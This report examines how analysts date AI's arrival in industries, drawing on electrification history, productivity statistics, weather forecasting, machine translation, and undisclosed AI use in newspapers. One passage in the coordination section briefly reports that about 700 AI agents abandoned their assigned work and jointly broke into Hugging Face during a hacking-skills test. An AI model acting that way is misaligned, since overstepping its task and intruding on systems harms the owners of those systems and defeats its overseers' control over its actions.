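# How AI changes industries without a clear starting date, and how analysts date the change afterwards

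## What it means to date a technology's arrival

Dating a technology's arrival means working out, usually years afterwards, when an industry came to depend on it. For artificial intelligence, the usual starting point is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, but the changes researchers have measured since then began at different times. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, the effect came almost at once. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) finds that posting was in steady decline eight weeks after the release, and estimates the overall fall at 15.6% relative to four other question-and-answer sites. In biomedical publishing, the share of papers written with help from large language models (programs like the one behind ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from a vast body of it) climbed from early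 2023 but reached half only in 2024, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak estimate in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and found that American workers aged 22 to 25 began to fall behind older ones at the start of 2023. The economists first reported a gap in August 2025, and it has kept widening. For productivity, meaning output per hour worked, there may be no change to date yet. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) call the effect small so far in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a survey of the evidence from the Federal Reserve.

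### Five meanings of a date

In this report, a transition is the change from an industry that works without a technology to one whose ordinary work depends on it. A marker is whatever an analyst observes to date that change, such as the share of users or a gap in employment. A transition takes years, during which some firms depend on the technology and others have never tried it. To give a single date, an analyst has to choose one event in the transition, and there are at least five candidates: the first working system, the first routine use, use by the majority, a measurable effect, and general recognition that something has changed.

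For the electronic computer, these five dates span half a century. One common date for the first working system is June 1948, when engineers at the University of Manchester ran a program held in a machine's own memory. (ENIAC, in Philadelphia, was calculating more than two years earlier, but its operators had to rewire it for each new problem.) Routine use followed quickly, in late 1951, when J. Lyons, a British chain of tea shops, put its own computer to work on the weekly costing of its bakeries. Computers took much longer to reach a majority of American households, 51% of which had one in 2000, according to the US Census Bureau. A measurable effect on productivity was also slow to appear. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up only around 1995. General recognition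 came well before that, and *Time* magazine made the computer its "Machine of the Year" for 1982.

So the public recognised the computer's importance more than a decade before economists could find its effect in the national figures, and nearly two decades before most households had one. The five dates need not come in a fixed order, and other dates are possible. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) uses a list of technological revolutions from earlier writers, and dates the start of the one it associates with the computer and the internet to 1983 in the text and 1980 in a table.

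ChatGPT's release date, 30 November 2022, is hard to place among the five. It does not mark the first working system, since ChatGPT was built on a model that had finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). It does not mark routine use either, since the company offered ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to collect feedback. General recognition followed within days, but hardly on the day itself. Willison (2023) quotes a press account of a launch so quiet that many OpenAI employees not directly involved did not notice it. Some who did notice bet on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. The date appeals to researchers mostly for practical reasons, because it is exact and nobody disputes what happened on it.

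The date of a measurable effect depends on how the effect is measured. Researchers can count every question on Stack Overflow week by week, so they can spot even a modest fall quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed monthly records on between 3.5 and 5 million employees to follow young workers in particular occupations, because the standard government surveys either do not collect the detail or are too imprecise for groups that small. If the two effects had been equally large and begun at the same time, analysts would still have found the fall in questions sooner. The date at which a series begins to diverge is therefore different from the date at which anyone could have noticed, and for the young workers the two are more than two years apart.

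### Unknown dates and indeterminate dates

Some dates exist but are unknown. For example, some biomedical researcher was the first to publish a paragraph rewritten by ChatGPT. Anyone with complete logs from OpenAI and the journals could identify the day it happened, but outsiders do not have those logs.

Even if the logs were public and recorded the origin of every sentence in every paper, researchers could not look up the day on which biomedical publishing came to depend on language models. The date is indeterminate because the change has no sharp boundary. Philosophers discuss the same difficulty with a heap of sand. Removing a single grain never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing enough grains does.

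Estimates for biomedical papers show how much the date of a transition can depend on which papers, and which parts of them, an analyst counts. Holzwarth and colleagues put the share of papers with signs of AI-assisted writing at 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, with standard errors of a few points. An analyst who dates the transition by majority use would therefore choose 2024. Counting only abstracts moves the date to 2025, when the share rose to 53% from 31% the year before. For Methods sections, the estimate for 2025 as a whole is still only 46%, although it reaches 54% in December. The estimates differ even more by country. In 2025 the share was 85% for papers whose first author worked in South Korea but 28% for those from the United Kingdom, which had not yet reached a majority. All these figures come from one collection of papers and one method, and narrower error margins would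 not bring the dates closer together.

Better data can resolve ignorance of a date, but not indeterminacy. Even an indeterminate date has limits. Nobody could sensibly put this transition in 2019, and by December 2025, with signs of AI assistance in 89% of papers, it would be odd to claim that it had not begun. An analyst can always make the question exact by fixing a threshold, such as half of all full papers in a calendar year, and then only missing data could prevent an answer. This is a good procedure as long as the threshold is stated. But a colleague who prefers to count abstracts has made no factual mistake, and more evidence won't change that colleague's mind. When two people disagree about a date, a useful test of whether the cause is ignorance or indeterminacy is whether they would still disagree if they had all the same records.

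### Technologies defined by what they go on to do

The same problem affects terms for very important technologies, because several of them describe what a technology does over time. A general-purpose technology is one that comes into use in most industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt a definition by the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors, on which such a technology "initially" has much scope for improvement and "eventually" has wide use, many uses and many spillover effects. An early electric motor could meet the first part of this definition, but could not meet the second until decades later. Carollo and colleagues think that AI already appears to have the three usual traits (wide use, further inventions and continued improvement), even though they find little effect on productivity so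 far. The two judgments are compatible, since economists often expect the gains from such a technology to come late.

Transformative AI is a much more demanding standard. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that funds work on AI risk, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The organisation later said that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it, because they assume it refers to the "fourth industrial revolution", a term that usually means something much smaller. To correct this impression, it charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far greater than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

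Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone still found the definition too vague because it didn't specify what would count as "comparable". They think all transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however determined, knowledgeable or well resourced. A society that tried to give up electricity now, for example, would probably lose a great many lives. Starting from this shared feature, they distinguish three levels of transformative change.

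| Level | What the AI could change irreversibly | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same, and strongly enough to shift the long-run measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

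Open Philanthropy's "transformative AI" belongs in the bottom row. Forecasts are hard to compare because one person can use the phrase for a change on the scale of the electric light and another for one on the scale of the end of hunting and gathering. The middle row also has an indicator that economists could in principle check, a pervasive rise in productivity.

Open Philanthropy's definition identifies transformative AI by its consequences, so nobody can confirm that a system qualifies until enough of them have arrived to judge. Someone in 2026 may believe that transformative AI already exists and may turn out to be right, but cannot yet know it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone avoid this problem by including "potential" in the definitions of all three of their levels, because nobody can be certain in advance what change a system will bring about. Policymakers can therefore use their terms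 today, but a claim about potential is very hard to refute, because a technology that changes little may still have had the potential to change more. Other writers prefer to set the threshold at a level of capability, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though the criteria for reaching that level raise difficulties of their own.

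Open Philanthropy says in a footnote that it does not expect effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution to be complete within a few decades. But it thinks there is a decent chance that developments in AI will have made them more or less inevitable by then, much as the results of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead. This moment of lock-in is a sixth meaning of a date, and the hardest to establish, because a historian has to judge what would have happened after 1810 if events had gone differently, and no statistical series records that. The difficulty affects the organisation's own 2016 forecast, which gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would be developed by 2036. If the effects take decades to show, people checking the forecast at the end of 2036 may be unable to say whether it came true.

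### Why the date matters

The date given for a technology's arrival affects which changes it can be credited with or blamed for. Productivity in American businesses outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). AI may not deserve credit for the difference, because the faster period began three years before anyone outside OpenAI could use ChatGPT, and growth over the latest year, covered by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is no higher than the average for the period. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent pickup probably has causes older than the spread of generative AI. Similarly, Iscenko and Millet (2026) dispute that AI explains the fall in entry-level jobs since November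 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who documented that fall, report some divergence before ChatGPT and do not claim to have shown the cause.

The choice of date also determines which years count as "before" in a before-and-after study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues set each group's employment to 1 in November 2022. By June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI (those where current systems could do or speed up much of the work) and had risen by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so their headline figure is that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A different base month would change this figure. They defend November 2022 on the grounds that the exposed occupations had by then returned to roughly their relative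 position before the pandemic.

A before-and-after comparison tends to understate a technology's effect if the technology was already in use in the "before" years. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare Stack Overflow questions from the two years before ChatGPT's release with those from the three years after. GitHub had been selling Copilot, an AI assistant that writes code, since June 2022, so their "before" period is not entirely free of AI. Copilot's influence on that period was probably slight, because they found no comparable shift in the topics people asked about when they repeated part of the analysis on an earlier window, 2019 to 2022.

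Finally, people need a date to judge whether a policy came in time. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content shortly after ChatGPT's release, which looks prompt if the change is dated from that release. But the ban applied to what people posted, and much of the site's loss came from questions they stopped posting. Han and colleagues estimate that basic questions fell from about a third of the total before the release to under 7% three years later.

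The order of events matters as well as their timing. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that AI may transform the economy, science and public reasoning at different times, and that each early change will alter what people can do about the later ones. Only people who live before the first transformation can prepare for it, though later generations can still work on the later ones. The choice of what a date means therefore has practical consequences for governments. A factory law passed in 1830 would have been early if the Industrial Revolution is dated by when most of its effects arrived, but twenty years late if it is dated by its lock-in, which Open Philanthropy tentatively places by 1810.

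## Why a technology changes an industry in small steps

A useful technology can be in an industry's workplaces for years before it changes the industry's results. For example, a clerk in an insurance office might spend an hour on each claim, including 20 minutes writing to the customer. An early AI tool drafts these letters so badly that correcting one takes 25 minutes, so the clerk ignores it. A few versions later, correcting a letter takes only 5 minutes, and the clerk starts using the tool. Each claim now takes 45 minutes, so the clerk can handle a third more claims in a day.

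Further improvements to the tool have a limited effect. Even if the letters needed no checking, a claim would still take 40 minutes, because the clerk has to phone the garage, look at the photographs and get a supervisor's signature. Unless those tasks change, better letters can never let the clerk handle more than 50% more claims than before. To gain more, the office has to change how it works, for example by paying small claims at once and inspecting a sample of them afterwards. But then the company has to decide how much fraud to tolerate, rewrite the rules and find other work for the supervisors. Offices will do this in different years, if at all, so the figures for the whole industry can rise smoothly even when each office changes abruptly.

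### Electric power in American factories

Economists often illustrate this delay with the electric motor. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) took up Solow's complaint about the missing productivity gains from computers. David argued that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Central power stations had opened in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories. It took roughly two more decades for their share to reach half.

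*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineers' papers and trade journals of the time to reconstruct how factories operated. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took about a third to three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

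The first large factories to use electricity kept nearly all of this. Their owners replaced the steam engine with a motor that turned the same shafts. A professor who visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895 found a single motor driving 1,200 looms. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, but the work inside went on as before.

During the 1890s some manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could then stop one department without stopping the others, and they typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But they faced the same limit as the insurance clerk, because fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product. Saving a quarter of the coal therefore lowered the total cost by less than 1%. Even free power would not have helped much, because the full cost of driving machinery, including the equipment and its upkeep,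 was probably closer to 5% of the total than 10%.

The large gain came from what engineers called unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. This looked extravagant because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so the motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the whole group. But with no shafts overhead, owners could place machines in the order the work passed through them, and cranes could travel above the floor. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter and have skylights. Machines also ran at a steadier speed because there were no long belts to slip.

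In 1901 F. B. Crocker, the professor who had visited Taftville, summarised manufacturers' reports that they often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. These estimates came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, and owners whose conversions had gone badly presumably had less reason to speak. Still, a 20% gain in output is far larger than a saving of less than 1% in cost.

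Manufacturers knew about the gain by 1901, but unit drive became the usual arrangement only in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, think the main reason was that replacing factories that still worked did not pay. The machines were also an obstacle because toolmakers had designed them for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range to unit drive. Cheap electricity was scarce too. In 1909 nearly two-thirds of factory motor capacity ran on current that the factories generated themselves, and power companies became the main suppliers only during the following decade. Engineers also disagreed about which system was best, and in 1926 one from General Electric still recommended group motors for many uses. A shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

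### The productivity surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how far the effect lagged behind the motors.

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | About 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose more than tenfold, but output per hour rose by only 28%. Over the next ten years, the share rose by about half and output per hour rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, suddenly rose by half. David and Wright use total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from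 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few industries cannot explain the surge.

Dating electrification by majority use gives a year shortly before 1919, while dating it by measurable effect gives the early 1920s. The two dates are close partly by luck. The electric share includes both motors turning old line shafts and motors on single machines, although only the second arrangement, called unit drive, brought the large gains. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which arrangement factories used, so Devine had to infer the spread of unit drive from textbooks, machine designs and the growth of the power companies.

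Electricity probably does not explain all of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. David found a statistical link between the growth of motor capacity and about half of it. He and Wright later stressed a second cause, the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year before 1914. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer, which suited electrified factories, where a mistake in one part of the plant could disrupt the rest.

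David and Wright examined Britain to see whether the pattern was unique to America. Britain's economy struggled in the 1920s, with an overvalued pound and lost export markets, but total factor productivity in its manufacturing also grew faster, at 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, compared with 0.6% before the war. The capital needed per unit of output fell in every group of industries. This is fairly good evidence that electrification mattered in both countries. However, real wages had also jumped in Britain, so the comparison does not separate the effect of electricity from that of wages.

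### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how. When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count it as investment, which is part of the economy's output. They also count the hours staff spend learning new software and redesigning procedures, but mostly miss the know-how that results, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later, the know-how helps produce goods that statisticians count, but they leave it out of the firm's capital, so measured productivity is too high. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

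Suppose the staff of a small firm work 10,000 hours a year and make 10,000 units. For two years they spend 1,000 of those hours each year reorganising their work around a new technology. In the third year they put all 10,000 hours into production again and make 11,500 units.

| Year | Hours spent reorganising | Units made | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
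| 1 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 11,500 | 1.15 | 1.11 |

The corrected figures count each hour of reorganising as one unit of output, which adds 1,000 units in each of years 1 and 2. By year 3 the firm owns know-how worth 2,000 units. If this know-how has to return 20% a year to recover the investment before it goes out of date, 400 of the units made in year 3 are a return on that investment. Subtracting them leaves 11,100 units, or 1.11 per hour. An economist with only the measured figures would see productivity fall by 10% and then rise by 28%, and would probably date the technology's effect to year 3, two years after the firm began to adopt it.

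Disappointing figures are no evidence that a boom is coming, because a firm that wastes 1,000 hours a year on software that never helps will also show 0.90 in years 1 and 2. When David and Wright compared electricity with computers, they thought the history showed that it was too early in 1999 to be disappointed with computers, but they denied that anyone could use it to predict a surge, let alone its timing. The same caution applies to AI. The economist Jason Furman sees early signs of a small gain in American productivity but considers them debatable, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). If firms are still reorganising, the true gain may be larger than the measured one, but only if the reorganising proves valuable.

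### Weather forecasting at ECMWF

Few organisations date their use of AI as exactly as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services. Its traditional model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), calculates future weather from the equations of physics. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) learned from records of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Even so, at least five dates could count as the arrival of AI in ECMWF's forecasting.

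| Date | Event | What it could date |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Groups outside ECMWF publish FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast | First skilful learned models |
| October 2023 | AIFS begins running four times a day, with public forecasts | First routine use |
| 25 February 2025 | AIFS becomes operational, producing one forecast at a time | Official adoption |
| 1 July 2025 | A version producing 51 slightly different forecasts becomes operational | Adoption for judging uncertainty |
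| 2026 | AIFS v2 adds waves and snow cover | Use across a wider range of forecasts |

Most people would date the change to February 2025, when AIFS became operational. *ECMWF's AI forecasts become operational* (ECMWF, 2025) reports that AIFS beat the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousand times less energy to make a forecast. A professor quoted in the University of Reading's *ECMWF AI forecasts become operational* (2025) called the day "a huge milestone". But AIFS had already been producing public forecasts for sixteen months, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). There is also a case for July 2025, because ECMWF (2025) said in its announcement that month that users get much more value from the full range of possible outcomes than from a single forecast, however accurate.

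If the transition means that ordinary work depends on the technology, even July 2025 may be too early. ECMWF runs AIFS beside the physics-based system and could still issue forecasts if it switched AIFS off. But AIFS cannot run without the physics-based system, which produces the estimate of the atmosphere's present state that AIFS starts from. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF prepared an upgrade that changed these estimates, the first version of AIFS became less accurate in tests, with errors in temperature near the ground growing by up to 20%. The team had to train AIFS v2 further on the new estimates, which solved the problem apart from a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic. The thousandfold energy saving also applies only to making a forecast, not to estimating the starting conditions.

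AIFS has nevertheless improved quickly since its launch. In August 2025 ECMWF released a version that corrected a fault in its rain and snow forecasts. AIFS v2 added wave forecasts, with height errors about 10% smaller than those of the upgraded physics-based system. Clare and colleagues also made the vertical movement of air more realistic, but this did not directly improve the usual accuracy scores, so an analyst who dated progress by those scores alone would have missed it.

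### Whether AI will spread faster than electricity

AI will probably change industries faster than electricity did. A factory owner who wanted unit drive needed motors, wiring and often a new building. Most offices already have computers and an internet connection, so they can start using AI with a subscription. ChatGPT's first users needed no new equipment. Unlike an electric motor, a language model can also help with its own adoption by rewriting old software, drafting new procedures and answering employees' questions about how to use it.

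Some historical evidence supports this view. Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, but David and Wright note that by the end of the 1930s British manufacturing used electric power about as widely as American manufacturing. Latecomers could copy what the pioneers had worked out. But somebody has to find a good arrangement before others can copy it, and in most industries nobody has yet shown what an office or laboratory designed around AI should look like.

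Existing devices also shorten only the first part of the delay. Electric motors already drove a quarter of American factory machinery in 1909, but productivity didn't surge until more than a decade later. The faster view therefore depends mostly on the claim that AI can speed up the reorganisation itself.

### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that better AI tools will be enough. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, built an economic model in which firms can employ people, AI agents or both. They distinguish competence, how well a worker does particular tasks, from coordination, how well workers continue to work together as a firm grows. They present the results as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts.

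In their worked example, a firm with m workers, competence L and average coordination c produces

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which grows quickly while the firm is small and then levels off. The last term is the output lost to coordinating everyone, which keeps growing with firm size as long as coordination, c, is below 1. Output per worker is therefore highest at a size of 1.75/(1−c) − 1. The best size is 6 workers when c is 0.75, between 16 and 17 when it is 0.9, and about 57 when it is 0.97. When c is 1 or above there is no best size, because a bigger firm always produces more per worker. L does not appear in the formula for the best size, so doubling everyone's competence doubles output but leaves the best size unchanged.

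A firm's weakest skill limits its competence. The example includes coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. Either kind alone has a competence of 1.8, but an evenly mixed team reaches 5. An AI that matches the average person working alone can therefore be less competent than a team of people with different strengths. When Imas and colleagues add such an AI to the example, all fourteen people keep their jobs, although the specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 because AI makes their products cheaper.

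Imas and colleagues argue that current AI is much better at tasks than at coordination. They cite one study in which groups of AI agents failed at 41 to 87% of tasks, and another in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70%. Both studies date from 2025, so they may understate what agents can do now. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents jointly broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown because the agents had abandoned their assigned work, but it also suggests that hundreds of agents can cooperate when they settle on a shared aim.

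Improvements in AI's task skills and in its coordination can displace people in different ways, which matters for dating the change. In one scenario, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while its task skills improve from 3 to 3.4. A firm that employs both people and AI gradually replaces its 4.58 specialists (the model allows fractions of a worker) and has none left when the AI's skills reach about 3.3. In the other, AI task skills stay at 4 while coordination improves from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when firms made up entirely of AI become cheaper than firms made up of people and all twelve jobs disappear at once. AI can therefore displace people suddenly well before its coordination reaches 1, the level at which it could run a firm of unlimited size.

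The model tracks employment against capability rather than time, so neither scenario includes dates. It also assumes that firms reorganise as soon as doing so is profitable. American manufacturers took about two decades to reorganise, so a change that is sudden in the model could still be slow in practice.

On this account, the devices that people already own can speed up the use of AI for separate tasks, but they do little to help AI agents work well together. To help a firm reorganise, AI would need some of the coordination ability that Imas and colleagues think it lacks. If agents do become good at coordinating, the quickest change may come from new firms, which have no old procedures to replace. Power companies similarly found it easier to sell unit drive to manufacturers putting up new buildings than to those with a working steam plant. The share of existing firms that use AI could then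 be a poor guide to when the industry changed, because the change would appear first as new firms opening and old ones closing.

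## Why AI use often goes unannounced

Firms rarely have to tell the public when they start using AI, and some start without knowing it. A software supplier may add AI to a product that the firm has used for years. Employees may paste their work into a chatbot without telling their manager. Managers who do know may keep quiet because they expect customers to trust the product less. In all these cases, the firm's public statements don't show when its work changed.

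### Google Translate's switch in 2016

A supplier can change how a product works internally, as Google did with Google Translate. Until 2016 it split each sentence into words and phrases and translated them largely separately. Google then replaced this method with a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples. The new system translates the whole sentence at once. Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, reported that it cut errors by 55 to 85% on several major language pairs, as judged with the help of bilingual raters. Both worked at Google, so this was the company's own assessment.

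*The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) opens late on a Friday night in November, when Jun Rekimoto, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, saw social media posts about a sudden improvement in Google Translate. To test it, he translated the opening of Hemingway's "The Snows of Kilimanjaro" into Japanese and had Google translate it back into English. To a native speaker, the only real sign of a machine was a missing article before "leopard". A day earlier, the result would have been barely grammatical. By dawn, Google Translate was the top trend on Japanese Twitter. Google presented the new system to journalists in London four days later.

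Google had announced the neural system more than six weeks earlier, though this account, read alone, can suggest that users caught the company making a secret change.

| Date in 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 September | Google announces the neural system, uses it for all Chinese-to-English translation and promises more languages over the coming months |
| 11 November | Rekimoto and other Japanese users notice the improvement |
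| 12 November | A Japanese news site reports that Google seems to have introduced the system for Japanese |
| 15 November | Google announces neural translation between English and eight languages, including Japanese |

The date of Rekimoto's discovery comes from counting back four days from the announcement, which *Why Google's Translation App Is About to Get Much Better* (Eadicicco, 2016) places on a Tuesday. That date fits the Japanese report, *Google翻訳が進化!?* (ねとらぼ, 2016), which appeared the next morning. ねとらぼ linked the improvement to the September announcement but could only presume that the new system was in place. Its tests still produced some garbled sentences, although a Japanese phrase that Google had once translated as "Episode 78" now came out as "Good bye, my love".

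People could have known that neural translation was coming, but not when it would reach Japanese. Google announced the switch only a few days after making it. It later wrote, in *Higher quality neural translations for a bunch more languages*, that people from Brazil to Japan had "discovered" the improvement that November.

The change on 15 November covered only part of Google Translate. The eight languages in Google's *Found in translation* accounted for just over 35% of Translate's queries, and the company planned to extend the change to the rest of its 103 languages by the end of 2017. A business that used the service did not have to decide anything on any of these dates. If surveyed in October and again in December about whether it used machine translation, it would have given the same answer both times, although the translations had improved a great deal.

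### Machine translation and translators' jobs

Nine years later, the economists Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025) published a study of how machine translation had affected translators' jobs. They began their analysis in 2010, when Google released Translate as a mobile app, rather than at the neural switch. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. In *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without widespread use of the technology. Demand for foreign language skills in other jobs also fell, including for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

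Comparing places helps rule out national causes, such as a recession, that affect every place similarly. But places that use Google Translate heavily may differ in other ways. A city with many recent immigrants, for example, might have both more interest in the app and more need for interpreters. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how much people use the app but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, which check whether a method finds an effect where there should be none. Both supported the result. The main weakness is probably the measure of use, because the economists had data on regional interest in Google Translate but not on how much text people translated with it.

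Nobody announced the loss of these 28,000 jobs, because most of them were never created. A company that would have hired a second translator in 2014, but found the app good enough for routine letters, had no redundancy to report. Analysts can detect this kind of loss only with a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the technology.

Other evidence points to different dates. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* starts from Google's switch to neural translation in 2016 and 2017, and finds that it reduced the number of jobs for human translators on a large online marketplace. The Financial Times's *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes two turning points in the number of translators and interpreters employed in the US. The number rose steeply until around 2010, then barely grew. It has fallen markedly in the last five years, and translators' share of all employment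 is now almost 20% below its peak.

These findings are compatible. A mediocre free app could have reduced hiring in 2010, better translations could have taken work from freelancers in 2016, and language models could have cut employment later. But an analyst who dated the whole transition from Google's 2016 announcement would count the previous six years as unaffected, even though machine translation was already holding back employment.

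Employment figures also don't show changes in the work itself. The Financial Times reports that agencies that once paid people to translate subtitles from scratch began sending them machine translations to correct. One Czech translator said that a large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it made this change. The translator still counts as employed, and viewers can't tell that a machine wrote the first draft.

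### Workers who hide their use of AI

Employees have reasons not to mention that they use AI. If a worker uses a chatbot to finish a report in half the time and admits it, the manager may assign a second report or start to wonder whether the job is necessary. The firm may also have banned the tool. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025, over half of the employees who used AI at work said they had avoided revealing it.

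The survey relied on what people were willing to admit, so it could understate how many people hide their AI use. Hidden use also makes company records less useful for dating adoption. A manager who reports when the firm adopted AI may give the date it bought a licence, even if half the staff had been using free accounts for a year. Declarations of AI use, such as those in medical preprints, have a similar weakness because they depend on what each writer chooses to report.

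### AI-written articles in American newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, tried to measure AI use without relying on anyone to admit it. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025, and ran them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mix of human and AI writing, or 9.1% in total.

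The rate was 1.7% at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It also varied by subject, from 4.3% for articles on conflict and war to 27.7% for weather reports. It was 8% for articles in English and 31% for articles in other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of English articles by machine, Pangram became less likely to flag them, so machine translation alone probably does not explain the difference.

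The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any disclosure of AI use. In 193 of them (96.5%), the author had disclosed nothing. The researchers also report that 94% of the publishers did not disclose AI use, but this figure appears to come from the newspapers' general policies rather than from labels on articles. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy allowing AI, two had one prohibiting it, and 186 had none.

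A missing disclosure does not show that anyone meant to deceive. Russell and colleagues cannot tell what AI contributed to a mixed article, and some writers may have used it only to tidy their sentences. Others may not have known that AI was involved. In one article that Pangram judged human-written, the researchers found a quotation that seemed AI-generated, probably because the person quoted had used AI to answer the reporter.

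Editors can also be unaware of AI use, and so unable to announce it, when contributors don't disclose it. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion articles in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* for AI use, compared with 0.7% of the same papers' news articles. Most of the flagged opinion pieces were by occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives, while regular columnists had rates below 0.5%.

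### How far to trust the detector

Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, took part in the audit. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who co-wrote the audit, also wrote the technical report on how Pangram works. The company has an interest in showing that its product is accurate and that undisclosed AI is common, so its estimate that Pangram wrongly flags only 0.001% of human-written news deserves some caution.

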